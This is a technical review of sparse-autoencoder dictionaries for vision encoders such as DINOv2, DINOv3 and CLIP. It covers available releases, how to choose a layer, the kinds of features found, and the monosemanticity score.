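DinoVision, a website from Harvard's Kempner Institute, lets people browse 32,000 concepts from DINOv2. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained its dictionary on 1.4 million ImageNet images. The encoder is the Base-size DINOv2 with four registers, and the SAE uses all 261 of its tokens: 256 patches, the CLS token and the registers. Only eight features are active per token on average, yet R² is above 88%. The SAE is archetypal, so each atom must be a weighted average of real activations, which is intended to make the dictionary more reproducible. The browser's data files record how often each concept fires and which others it connects to, so users can move from one concept to related ones.

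For DINOv3, the 2025 successor to DINOv2, there are some more specialised releases:

- *SAIL* (2026) provides Matryoshka SAEs for DINOv3 and for BiomedParse, a medical image model. Their nested dictionaries have 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features. Both learned from CT and MRI scans, so they suit medical work and are a poor choice for photographs.
- *Feature Atlas* displays all 12,288 features of an SAE for DINOv3 ViT-S, the small version. Clicking on a feature brings up its nearest neighbours. It accompanies a blog post, *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, that treats each image as a single vector of 384 numbers, so it's good for exploring whole-image concepts but doesn't locate them.
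- Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 16,384 features on patch tokens from three sizes of DINOv3. Their code includes instructions for reproducing the results.

Dictionaries for a multimodal chatbot may not cover its image encoder. *MMDiff* offers SAEs for all 26 language-model layers of PaliGemma 2 and all 32 of LLaVA-MORE, two open models that accept images. These SAEs decompose the language model's activations, and their training loss excludes image-token positions. They are useful for studying how training on images changed the way the model handles text, but not what the image encoder detects.

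SigLIP users may have to train their own dictionary. Chiaburu and colleagues have shared code for SAEs on SigLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained with labels, but their datasets each have only a few thousand to about 20,000 images, which is small for a general dictionary.

### Code for training a new dictionary

Prisma, *saev* and Overcomplete are the main libraries for working with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on vision models. Stevens's code is now Imageomics' *saev*, under the permissive MIT licence. It is the most visibly active of the three, with a page that was still up to date in July 2026 and continued use in new research. For example, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used it in *SAE Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* to train a patch-level SAE that helps describe insect body parts. It is a good choice for large runs on patch tokens.

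The Kempner Institute's *Overcomplete*, by Thomas Fel and colleagues, is a compact library for comparing methods. It has ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, as well as older techniques such as non-negative matrix factorisation, which also describes data as sums of parts. Users supply the activations, which the library's page recommends storing with Prisma. The page lists no pretrained weights, and the tutorial on archetypal SAEs, the type used for DinoVision, is still marked "coming soon". Version 0.3.0 was packaged with Python 3.14, so the library was still getting updates around that Python version's release in October 2025.

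| Release | Encoder | Layers and tokens | Features | Training images | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal | CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION) | 8 layers, all tokens | 65,536 | LAION-2B | Locating concepts; comparing layers |
| Prisma | CLIP ViT-B/32, DINO Base | Every layer; tokens vary by file | 49,152 in the main CLIP set | Mostly ImageNet | Following a concept through the encoder |
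| OSU NLP Group | CLIP ViT-B/16, DINOv2 ViT-B/14, BioCLIP | One dictionary per encoder, patches | About 24,000 | ImageNet; wildlife for BioCLIP | Comparing encoders; steering demos |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 Base with registers | One dictionary, all tokens | 32,000 | ImageNet | Browsing concepts |
| *SAIL* | DINOv3, BiomedParse | One dictionary per encoder | Up to 8,192 | CT and MRI scans | Medical images |

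### What language models have that image encoders lack

Gemma Scope covers every layer of two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, at three places in each layer and in more than one width, so researchers can change the layer, the width or the model size while keeping the training recipe fixed. The vision releases differ in all of these. If a DinoVision feature looks cleaner than a Prisma one, the reason could be the encoder, the sparsity, the tokens or the type of SAE.

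Later projects can also build on a shared suite. *MMDiff* compares its PaliGemma 2 dictionaries with Gemma Scope's, because PaliGemma 2 was built from a Gemma 2 model. A similar study of how an image encoder changes when it becomes part of a chatbot would need matching dictionaries for the encoder before and after. Prisma comes closest to this kind of coverage, but only for Base-size encoders.

Language-model features are also easier to search. The public website Neuronpedia hosts many of them with automatically written descriptions, whereas people using a vision dictionary often have to work out a feature's concept from example images.

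### How to choose one

A dictionary should first match the encoder weights, and then the tokens it was trained on should suit the use, with patch tokens for locating a concept and the CLS token for describing whole images. A dictionary trained on all tokens can do either in principle, but the layer matters. In Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal's suite, layer 2 has the highest explained variance, yet only 2 of the 2,048 features examined were active on the CLS token. Patches make up 256 of the 257 tokens, so good overall reconstruction is almost no evidence of good reconstruction on the CLS token.

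Reconstruction is also a poor way to pick a layer. Stevens and colleagues tested their DINOv3 dictionaries on scenes in which people had labelled every region. For each of about 150 classes, such as "person" or "toilet", they found the single feature that best predicted which patches belonged to it, then scored how well that feature ranked those patches above the rest (1 is perfect). In the large DINOv3, the best SAE at layer 14 left 25% of the variance unexplained and scored 0.08 on average, while the best SAE at layer 24, the final layer, left 70% unexplained and scored 0.32. The final-layer SAE also used far fewer features per patch (6.5 compared with 91), which explains some of the difference in reconstruction. Later layers scored better in the small and base versions too. The last layer is therefore a sensible default for patch concepts in DINOv3, but for CLS features in CLIP, layer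 20 is the better choice judging by the sorting test.

Reconstruction is more useful for checking whether a chosen dictionary suits a new set of images. A user can first run the dictionary on ordinary photographs and compare the result with the published figure. A much worse result usually points to a mistake in the set-up, such as the wrong layer or a missing normalisation step. The user can then run it on the new images. If the error per token is much higher than on the photographs, the dictionary probably lacks atoms for some of what the new images contain, and an inactive feature isn't good evidence that a concept is absent. R² alone can mislead here because a set of very similar X-rays, for example, has little variance, so the same error gives a lower R².

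It also helps to check that a classifier gives the same answers from the reconstruction, as Zaigrajew and colleagues did. Even a dictionary that passes may have no feature for a rare concept. Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs on 56,300 fish pictures and found good features for nine of ten labelled body parts, but the features matched the rarer parts less well. For unusual subjects, training a dictionary on one's own images may work better than downloading one.

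## What do the features of CLIP's image encoder respond to?

In CLIP's image encoder, people have found features that respond to hens, smiles, Christmas, the colour yellow and the printed word "MILK". The features in a trained dictionary have no labels, so people have to work out what each one responds to. How far a label can be trusted depends on the method they used.

### Reading a feature

As with neurons, the usual first step is to look at the images that activate a feature most. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) calls these reference images and ranks them by the feature's average activation over all patches. This ranking favours concepts that fill the picture, so the top images for a small-object feature will mostly be close-ups. Top images also leave out weak activations. For example, a feature whose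 ten top images all show hens may still activate weakly on hundreds of images without hens.

A feature's top images also depend on the dataset. One of Lim and colleagues' features responds to hockey and skating. Among photographs of food, its top images include one with a hockey game in the background and one of a game character on roller skates. Among photographs of flowers and pets, its top images have no clear connection with hockey or skating, and its average activation is low. Every feature has top images in every dataset, so researchers should check how strongly those images activate a feature before naming it.

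A heat map shows where in an image a feature fires. Lim and colleagues multiply each patch by the feature's activation there, so that only the parts where it fires stay visible. In two very different pictures of hens, the same feature highlights the bird in both, while features for "yellow" and "net" each fire in only one of the pictures. Attention mixes information between patches, so a bright patch shows where the encoder holds the information, which may not be where the object is.

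Class labels give a rough measure of how broad a feature is. Lim and colleagues add up a feature's activation for each ImageNet class, convert the sums to shares $p_c$, and compute the entropy $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. A feature that fires on one class has entropy 0, and one that fires equally on eight has entropy log 8, or about 2.1. A "dog" feature and a "blue" feature can both score high, since each covers many classes. To separate them, Lim and colleagues also measure how far apart the numbers of a feature's classes are, because related classes, such as dog breeds, have nearby numbers in ImageNet.

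A language model that accepts images can also write the description. In the standard version of this method, the model sees the top examples, writes an explanation, and uses it to predict activations on new examples. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) object that this method is expensive, not always reliable, and doesn't check whether a feature means the same thing in images and in text. A description based only on top images also misses anything the feature responds to that those images don't show.

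### Kinds of features

The table groups features that researchers have named in CLIP. The layer numbers refer to Base-size encoders with 12 layers.

| Kind | Examples | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and parts | Hen, dog's nose | Layer 11 (Lim and colleagues) |
| Colours and shapes | Yellow; a triangular outline | Layer 11 for yellow, layers 5 and 8 for the outline (Lim and colleagues) |
| Scenes and themes | Christmas, hockey or skating | Layer 11 (Lim and colleagues) |
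| | Land and water backgrounds | Several layers (Joseph and colleagues) |
| | Lights in darkness | Final embedding (Zaigrajew and colleagues) |
| Written words | "MILK", greetings such as "hello" | Layer 11 (Lim and colleagues) |
| People and attributes | Smile, beard, glasses, blonde hair | Final embedding (Zaigrajew and colleagues) |
| Number and nationality | Groups of three, Ireland, Germany | Final embedding (Zaigrajew and colleagues) |

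Lim and colleagues also find features for a shared visual style, which fire on many classes. Researchers picked out all of these examples, so we can't infer from them how common each kind is. Many features can't be named at all. In Lim and colleagues' dictionary, one large cluster of features fires rarely and weakly, and many of those that also have high label entropy make no sense to a person. A second cluster fires often and strongly and contains more of the features that people can interpret.

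The features for written words are the most specific to CLIP's training, in which an image of a sign or label often comes with a caption that repeats its text. Some respond both to a word and to pictures of what it names, and Lim and colleagues show examples for "tooth", "cupcake" and "Christmas". Because CLIP responds to written words, writing "tiger" across a photograph of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. To find the features involved, Joseph and colleagues added misleading words to images and looked for features that became more active. They then included any feature whose atom had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one of these. This gave 495 of the 49,152 features in the last layer, about 1%, though such a low threshold probably includes some that have little to do with text.

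There is less evidence on how features differ between layers. Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries at layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 and compared them on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. At layer 11, the top features for a patch of the bridge represented the bridge itself. At layers 5 and 8 they represented its triangular shape, and at layer 2 they were hard to interpret. This fits the usual view that vision networks build objects out of simpler shapes. However, the dictionaries also differ in sparsity. From the earliest layer to the latest, their average L0 is 243, 299, 182 and 149, so some of the early features may be hard to interpret because so many are active at once.

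Joseph and colleagues suggest a different ordering, based on which layer is best for removing a concept. Removing land and water backgrounds worked best at layer 2, and removing blonde hair worked best at layers 7 and 8. They hypothesise that diffuse concepts are easiest to separate in early layers, before the encoder mixes them with others, and that local attributes are easiest to separate later. The layer 2 result is weak support, because the edit improved accuracy on the worst group by only about two percentage points, and layer 5 was best under a looser rule for choosing features.

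For the CLS token, Joseph and colleagues' dictionaries have few active features in early layers and many more from about layers 6 and 7. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal also found few active features in early layers.

### PatchSAE and what adaptation changes

Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE, a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and 49,152 features, on layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/16. Earlier work on CLIP had mostly used the CLS token, but they also trained on all 196 patches, which makes the heat maps possible. To describe a whole image, they count the patches on which each feature's activation exceeds 0.2. They add up these counts over the images of a class to find the features typical of it.

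PatchSAE's features affect how CLIP classifies images. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 68.3% with the original activations, 64.8% with PatchSAE's reconstruction, and 0.1% with every feature set to zero. Removing the features most typical of each class reduced accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random features had little effect. Keeping only a class's typical features preserved much of the accuracy, but this is weaker evidence because the choice of features to keep seems to depend on the image's true class, which would give the classifier information about the correct answer.

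Adaptation fits a general model to a new task with a small amount of training. In their main experiment, Lim and colleagues investigated why adapting CLIP with a method called MaPLe helps. MaPLe freezes the original weights and adds a few trainable tokens to the inputs of CLIP's image and text encoders and to their first few layers. For each of 11 datasets, it trains these tokens on a few examples from half of the classes. The adapted encoder might detect concepts it missed before, or it might detect the same concepts but connect them to the classes differently.

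Because adaptation doesn't change CLIP's weights, the same dictionary can be run on CLIP before and after adaptation to compare each class's typical features. The table gives average numbers per class for five of the datasets, along with accuracy on the classes MaPLe trained on.

| Dataset | Typical before and after | Only before | Only after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
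| Food101 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 84.9% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Flowers102 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

The clearest case is Flowers102, where adaptation removed almost three quarters of the errors but hardly changed the typical features. When Lim and colleagues kept only a class's top few features, the adapted model still classified more images correctly than the original did with the same features. They conclude that adaptation mostly changes how existing concepts map to classes. Before adaptation, for example, CLIP might detect a flower's spotted petals but not connect them to the right species name.

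On classes that MaPLe was not trained on, accuracy fell slightly for Flowers102 (69.3% to 68.4%) and more for EuroSAT (62.4% to 55.8%), as one would expect if MaPLe had learned connections for particular classes. But on other datasets, accuracy improved for both the trained and untrained classes.

EuroSAT is the main exception to this conclusion. Some class-specific features became active only after adaptation, while some features unrelated to the class stopped being active. General features for aerial views stayed active throughout. Satellite images are very different from CLIP's usual photographs, so adaptation may have to change which features the encoder detects as well as how it uses them.

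The method is also better at finding concepts that CLIP already had than new ones. The dictionary was trained on the original CLIP, so if adaptation created a direction that CLIP never used, PatchSAE would have no atom for it and the change would end up in the reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues trained a second dictionary on an adapted model and got similar results when they removed features, but that model was adapted to ImageNet, where adaptation had little room to improve the model.

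The conclusion may not extend to methods that change the weights. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* tests one of these, LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to the existing weights. When a dictionary trained on the original CLIP was used on the adapted model, its reconstruction error rose and the accuracy after reconstruction fell as the images became less like ImageNet's. A comparison that uses only that dictionary could therefore miss much of the change on a dataset like EuroSAT.

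### Smiles, nationalities and a biased classifier

Zaigrajew and colleagues matched only 140 of their 6,144 features to the text embedding of a word. One of these is "smile", whose top images show smiling people and whose top captions describe them. Other features stand for groups of three, or for Ireland and Germany. The unmatched features aren't necessarily meaningless, because the vocabulary contains only single words and a concept that needs a phrase can't get a good name.

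Zaigrajew and colleagues used the feature names to explain image search results. For a picture of an Irish police vehicle, the two closest images showed an Irish and a British police vehicle, and the researchers explained these matches by the strongest features the images shared with the query. When they increased the "germany" feature in a police-vehicle image, the closest match other than the image itself became a German police vehicle.

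They also looked for bias in a classifier that predicts gender from CLIP embeddings of celebrity faces. The "bearded" feature was associated with the answer "male", "blonde" with "female", and "glasses" weakly with "male". Raising these features in individual photographs pushed the classifier's answer in the same directions. The link with beards is expected, but putting on glasses shouldn't change the predicted gender. Because the classifier was trained on one set of celebrity photographs, its biases don't show that CLIP itself associates glasses with men. The experiment does show that named features can reveal which cues a classifier uses.

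### Features for images only or text only

Since CLIP's training pulls matching images and captions together, one might expect a single "surfboard" feature to fire on both. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that this is rare. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on 600,000 image and caption embeddings from each of four models, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. For each feature they computed a modality score,

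$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]$ is the feature's average strength on images and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]$ its average strength on captions. A feature that fires only on images scores 1, one that fires only on captions scores 0, and one that fires equally on both scores 0.5. In all four models the scores piled up at 0 and 1. Weighting each feature by its average strength made the split sharper still, with almost all of the total going to features of one kind. (The features for written words in images are a separate matter, since they respond to text that the image encoder sees as pixels.)

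Many features that fire only on images or only on captions have directions that are almost unrelated to that difference. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction as a classifier, measuring how well an embedding's position along it separates images from captions. Some of the strongest features separated them almost perfectly, but many others, especially in CLIP, did little better than chance.

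Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's cut-off, which can turn a small difference in the embeddings into an all-or-nothing difference in the code. Suppose a surfboard feature's encoder output is typically 0.50 on images of surfboards and 0.45 on captions about them. If the SAE keeps only outputs above 0.48, the feature fires on the images but not on the captions.

They argue that pairs of features still link images and text. They define a bridge score to find these pairs, multiplying how strongly an image feature and a text feature activate together on matching image-text pairs by the cosine similarity of the two features' dictionary directions. For example, an image feature for surfboards connects to a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

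Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) give a more geometric explanation in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They trained separate SAEs on images and captions, then picked the image feature and the text feature that best detected each of 65 object categories. The directions of the paired features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49, or an angle of about 61 degrees. Training noise doesn't seem to explain this, because matched features from two separately trained image SAEs, or two text SAEs, were closer together.

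If the directions differ this much, training an SAE to reconstruct both favors learning two features. Lee and colleagues show that when one atom must represent two directions with cosine similarity $\rho$, its best position is halfway between them, which loses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the squared strength of each, or about a quarter for $\rho = 0.49$. They therefore train the two dictionaries separately, then pair features that fire together on matching images and captions. With the paired codes, the right caption came first for only 16.0% of images, though this was up from 6.1% with a single shared SAE of the same total size.

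The two explanations are compatible, since a cut-off can exaggerate an existing difference in direction. Lee and colleagues provide the more direct evidence, because they compare features for the same labelled object. Their evidence also suggests caution about naming features from text embeddings, because an image feature's direction can be far from that of the matching word.

Yan and colleagues report a similar division within CLIP, but their evidence is weaker. In most of their analysis, they sort the 1,024 neurons of CLIP's output, rather than SAE features, by whether images or text activate them more. Removing the 426 image-dominated neurons reduced accuracy on an image task from 77.6% to 75.0%, but removing 426 random ones reduced it to 75.7%. They also describe neurons shared by images and text as the majority, but report only 44 of them.

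A sparse code can avoid the split. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into CLIP's own training instead of adding an SAE afterwards. The resulting features stay multimodal because the same training also pushes matching images and captions toward similar codes, whereas an ordinary SAE is trained only to reconstruct each embedding.

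## What do features respond to in vision transformers trained without text?

DINOv2 has no text encoder, so researchers can't name its features by comparing them with word embeddings. Fel and colleagues used the DinoVision dictionary, which has 32,000 features for DINOv2 with registers. They worked out which features matter most in each of three uses of DINOv2: classifying images, dividing scenes into labelled regions (segmentation), and estimating how far away things are. They then looked at what those features respond to.

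### Measuring a feature's importance to a task

To use DINOv2 for a task, people often freeze it and train a linear head on its output. For each possible answer $c$, such as "rabbit", the head has a weight vector $w_c$, and the score for that answer is the dot product $w_c \cdot x$. Replacing $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction gives, apart from a constant,

$$w_c \cdot x \approx \sum_i z_i \,(v_i \cdot w_c).$$

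The head is now a linear function of the feature strengths, and the weight of feature $i$ is the alignment between its atom and $w_c$. Fel and colleagues define the feature's importance as its mean strength times this alignment, $\mathbb{E}[z_i]\,(v_i \cdot w_c)$. A feature with a mean strength of 0.2 and an alignment of 0.5 has an importance of 0.1. A rarer feature with a mean strength of 0.01 and an alignment of 0.9 has an importance of 0.009, although it may matter more in the few images where it fires.

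For linear heads, several standard attribution methods give the same ranking, so the definition is reasonable. But it measures a feature's average contribution, not how well the feature distinguishes images. A feature that fires equally on every image can rank high even though it adds the same amount to every image's "rabbit" score. The sum also leaves out the reconstruction error, which the original head can use.

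Classification uses the most features in the dictionary, followed by segmentation and then depth. Fel and colleagues think this is probably because the classification head has 1,000 outputs. They also find that the top 100 features for a task have more similar directions than 100 random features, and suggest that each task uses its own specialised part of the dictionary. Some of this similarity would appear anyway, because features that align with the same few weight vectors tend to point in similar directions. The top features for a head with random weights would be a better control than randomly chosen features.

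### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features fires across much of the image but not on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features and found that they fire more strongly when the animal is visible, although they look like background detectors. To test this, the researchers hid random parts of the image, ran the result through DINOv2 and the SAE, and recorded the feature's activation, using 8,000 runs for each explanation. They scored each region by how much more active the feature was when that region stayed visible, and the animal scored highest.

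A feature like this can help because the classification head takes the CLS token and the average of all patch tokens as input. If a rabbit covers 40 of the 256 patches, the other 216 have more than five times as much weight in that average as the rabbit patches.

Fel and colleagues interpret Elsewhere features as a learned negation, meaning that the object is in the image but not in this patch. They also suggest that spreading the evidence this way helps when something partly hides the object. The masking experiment shows that the features depend on the object, but it doesn't test either idea. A simpler explanation is that attention copies information about the rabbit into the background patches, and the SAE learns one feature for "background in a picture with a rabbit". The rabbit's own patches would activate other features, such as ones for ears or fur, and DINOv2 wouldn't need to compute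 any negation.

Separate evidence suggests that background tokens depend on objects. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) measures how much DINOv2's background tokens change when the image is cropped. At two intermediate layers, background tokens near an object changed about 1.35 times as much as those farther away. The ratio fell to about 0.9 when the researchers moved the object outlines to the wrong place, and untrained networks showed no effect. Moving the outlines also takes them away from the centre of the image, so position could explain part of the difference. The experiment didn't use an SAE, and the effect was strongest near the object, whereas Elsewhere features fire much more widely.

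Elsewhere features make heat maps misleading. A map of where the rabbit's Elsewhere feature fires would highlight the grass, and a reader might conclude that the classifier relies on the background. Researchers also need a masking test to see which part of the image the feature depends on.

### Boundaries and depth cues

The top 50 features for segmentation all fire along the edges of things, such as animal ears, the sides of towers and the spines of sea urchins. Their atoms also cluster tightly in the dictionary. Fel and colleagues identified these features by looking at where they fire, so the label "boundary" is less certain than if they had tested the features against hand-drawn outlines.

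The depth features had a more direct test. Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and measured how the activations of the 100 most important depth features changed. They blurred the whole image, applied a median filter to suppress shadows, kept only fine detail with a high-pass filter, enhanced soft edges, and warped the geometry to distort perspective. The features fell into three groups:

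| Depth cue | What the features respond to | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Converging lines, vanishing points | Warping, high-pass filtering |
| Shadow | Soft lighting gradients, cast shadows | Median filtering |
| Change in texture | Transitions between detailed and smooth areas | Blurring, median filtering |

People use similar cues to judge depth with one eye closed. DINOv2's training included no depth measurements, so it seems to have learned these cues from ordinary pictures. The three groups overlap, since many features react to several alterations. Median filtering affects both the shadow and the texture group, so its effect alone doesn't distinguish them. The group names are based partly on the images that activate each group.

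### Features that fire only on register tokens

Fel and colleagues also tested whether features fire more at certain token positions. For each feature, they averaged its activation at each of the 261 positions over 1.4 million images, then computed the entropy of the result. Low entropy means the feature fires at only a few positions. Most features have high entropy, but some fire mainly on one side of the image or along the bottom. Three features fire throughout the dataset and indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

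Hundreds of features fire only on the four register tokens. They respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, rippling reflections, wide-angle distortion and artistic style. Only one feature fires exclusively on the CLS token. It does so in every image, so it probably just identifies the token as CLS.

Registers make up 1.5% of the tokens, and a proportional share of the 32,000 features would be 480, so the number of register features is less surprising than Fel and colleagues find it. It is more unusual that only one feature fires exclusively on the CLS token, which suggests that the dictionary represents that token almost entirely with features that also fire on other tokens.

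The evidence for what the register features respond to is weaker than the evidence for the depth cues, because it comes from inspecting images that activate the features. A simple check would be to add motion blur to sharp photographs and see whether the "motion blur" feature activates.

### When features form during training

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) tracks features through 300 epochs of training to see when they form. The model is ViT-Tiny, a 12-layer transformer with only 192 dimensions. It was trained on ImageNet's class labels, without captions, but its training was also quite different from DINOv2's.

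They trained a separate SAE with 960 features on the CLS tokens from each layer at many points in training. To look for a feature at another layer or epoch, they measured the rank correlation between its activations on 50,000 images and those of the same SAE feature applied to the other layer or epoch. They did the same with the best match from the SAE trained there, and kept the higher correlation. They used these correlations to calculate each feature's average layer at each epoch, and counted a feature as migrating if its average shifted by more than one layer.

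Some features migrated, meaning that they became easiest to detect at a different layer. Most migration happened early in training and went towards earlier layers, perhaps because the network learned to compute those features in fewer layers. The average shift reached about 2.5 layers in the most affected parts of the network. Movement towards deeper layers was rare, peaking at 4% of features. Features in deep layers settled sooner than those in shallow ones.

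Järve and colleagues also found that the share of examined features that fired mainly on one ImageNet class rose from 8% after the first epoch to 33% at the end of training. They saw no clear link between this increase and migration.

The details of these trajectories are uncertain. Järve and colleagues count a feature as present wherever its correlation is more than half of its second-highest value, so even a feature with no good match anywhere else gets a trajectory. They didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. They also leave self-supervised models to future work, so their results don't show when DINOv2's Elsewhere or register features appear.

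### Features tuned to orientation

In the primary visual cortex, many cells respond best to edges at a particular angle. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (*IRIS*, 2026) looked for similar features in vision transformers. They tested DINOv2, DINOv3, MAE (trained to fill in hidden patches) and DeiT III (trained with labels), as well as encoders trained with text. For each model and layer, they trained an SAE with 2,048 features on 256 natural images. They then showed the model striped patterns at 36 angles, with different stripe widths and positions.

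If $r(\theta_k)$ is a feature's response to stripes at angle $\theta_k$, after subtracting its lowest response, its selectivity is

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k r(\theta_k)\, e^{2\mathrm{i}\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r(\theta_k)}.$$

The selectivity score is 1 for a feature that responds to only one angle and 0 for one that responds equally to every angle. The calculation doubles the angle because stripes at 0 and 180 degrees look the same. Mohan and colleagues count a feature as selective if its score is higher than at least 95% of the scores they get after shuffling the angles.

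Selective features were most common in early layers. MAE kept the most of them in deep layers, and DINOv3 had more than DINOv2. The selective features were tuned about as sharply as cells in the visual cortex. They also appear in CLIP-type encoders, so they can develop with or without text in training.

The count probably includes some features that hardly depend on orientation. Because the formula subtracts the lowest response, a feature whose response varies smoothly between 1.00 and 1.02 gets the same score as one that varies between 0 and 0.02. A linear regression on the full activations recovered orientation with an R² above 95% at every layer tested, so a decline in the count in deep layers doesn't mean that the model has lost the information.

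Mohan and colleagues also tracked orientation tuning during training, but in the neurons of a CLIP model rather than in SAE features. The number of orientation-selective neurons rose in early and middle layers and fell in deep layers. Because the model learned from captions, this isn't evidence about models trained without text.

### Describing the traits of insects

In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to find body parts worth describing, because biologists are slow to record traits such as leg shape and wing colour by hand. They chose DINOv2 Base because it distinguished insect species better than CLIP in a preliminary test (41% accuracy against 25%). They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of insect photographs. One feature fires on wings and another on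 antennae.

For each species, they select features that make up a larger share of the strong activations in that species than in its genus as a whole. They draw boxes around the patches where these features fire, then give three boxed images to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a language model that accepts images, and ask which traits the images share. A typical answer describes a leg as thin, elongated, light brown and segmented. The dataset contains about 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 images.

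Three of the paper's authors scored samples of 30 descriptions from 1 to 5, so the ratings aren't independent. The average was 3.91 with the boxes and 3.15 when the language model saw the images without them. The boxes helped less with a stricter filter on the features (3.58) and made almost no difference when a smaller language model replaced the large one (2.90 with boxes, 2.85 without). The smaller model was more likely to invent body parts in boxes that contained only background.

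The SAE used for the best score is not very sparse, with about 690 active features for 768-dimensional activations. Pahuja and colleagues therefore do much of the selection afterwards, with rules that keep only strong activations typical of a species.

As a practical test, they fine-tuned BioCLIP, the CLIP-style encoder for organisms, on the descriptions. Its accuracy at identifying insects in field photographs rose from 34.8% to 39.9%. However, fine-tuning with species names alone gave 39.6%, so nearly all the gain came from the extra labelled images rather than the trait descriptions.

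### Writing radiology reports

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) describes SAE-Rad, a system that writes reports on chest X-rays. Its encoder is Rad-DINO, a version of DINOv2 adapted to X-rays, and its SAE uses only the CLS token. The SAE is gated, which reduces shrinkage much as JumpReLU does.

Each X-ray in the training data comes with a written report, so a text-only language model can name the features. For each feature, the language model reads the reports for the X-rays that activate it most and writes a short description of what they have in common. Given a new X-ray, SAE-Rad collects the descriptions of all features that activate above a threshold, and a language model combines them into the "findings" section of a report. Neither step requires training the language model, so building the system takes much less compute than fine-tuning a large model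 on X-rays.

Abdulaal and colleagues describe SAE-Rad's scores on radiology-specific measures as competitive with the best existing systems on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. The argument for using it is therefore based more on its lower computing requirements and transparency than on its accuracy. A doctor can trace a sentence in a generated report back to a feature and the X-rays used to describe that feature.

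That link doesn't guarantee the sentence is right. If patients with a pacemaker often have an enlarged heart too, a feature that responds only to the pacemaker could get a description that mentions both, and SAE-Rad might then report an enlarged heart in a patient whose heart is normal. The CLS token doesn't indicate where in the X-ray a feature's evidence lies, so checking for this error would take a masking test like the one Fel and colleagues used for Elsewhere features.

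## Does each feature stand for one concept?

People named most of the features described so far by looking at a few images for each. This is too slow for a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, and it favours those that are easy to name. Pach and colleagues proposed the monosemanticity score (MS), which a computer can calculate for every feature without labels. They reasoned that if a feature stands for one concept, the images that activate it should resemble one another.

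### How to calculate the score

The score applies to one unit at a time, either an SAE feature or one of the encoder's own neurons. It needs a large, varied set of images that played no part in training the SAE. The steps are:

1. Embed every image with a second encoder, usually DINOv2, and compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of each pair of images.
2. Rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest in the set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the results $\tilde a_n$.
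3. Average the similarities, weighting each pair by the product of its two activations.

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

The weighting avoids having to decide how many top images to look at, a number that would suit some features better than others.

For example, suppose two koala images and two ruler images come from a larger set, which fixes the scale of the activations. Images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, images of different kinds have a similarity of 0, and the score is averaged over pairs of these four images only. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 on all four images gives each of the six pairs a weight of 0.25. Two pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and four have 0, so the score is 1.8 / 6 = 0.3. A feature with activations of 1 and 0.9 on the koalas and 0 on the rulers gives weight to only the koala pair,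 so its score is that pair's similarity, 0.9.

### Why dense units score low

The neuron's 0.3 is the average similarity of the six pairs. Any unit that activates equally on all images gets the dataset's average similarity, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) uses as its random baseline.

The formula also gives any neuron that is active on most images a score close to the dataset average, whatever the neuron encodes. Suppose 1% of the images show koalas, and a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on every koala image and 0.5 on all the others. Its activation separates the koala images from the rest perfectly. But koala images account for only 2% of its total activation, and pairs of them for about 0.04% of the weight, so its score is almost exactly the dataset average. If its activation on the other images were 0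 instead of 0.5, it would score 0.9.

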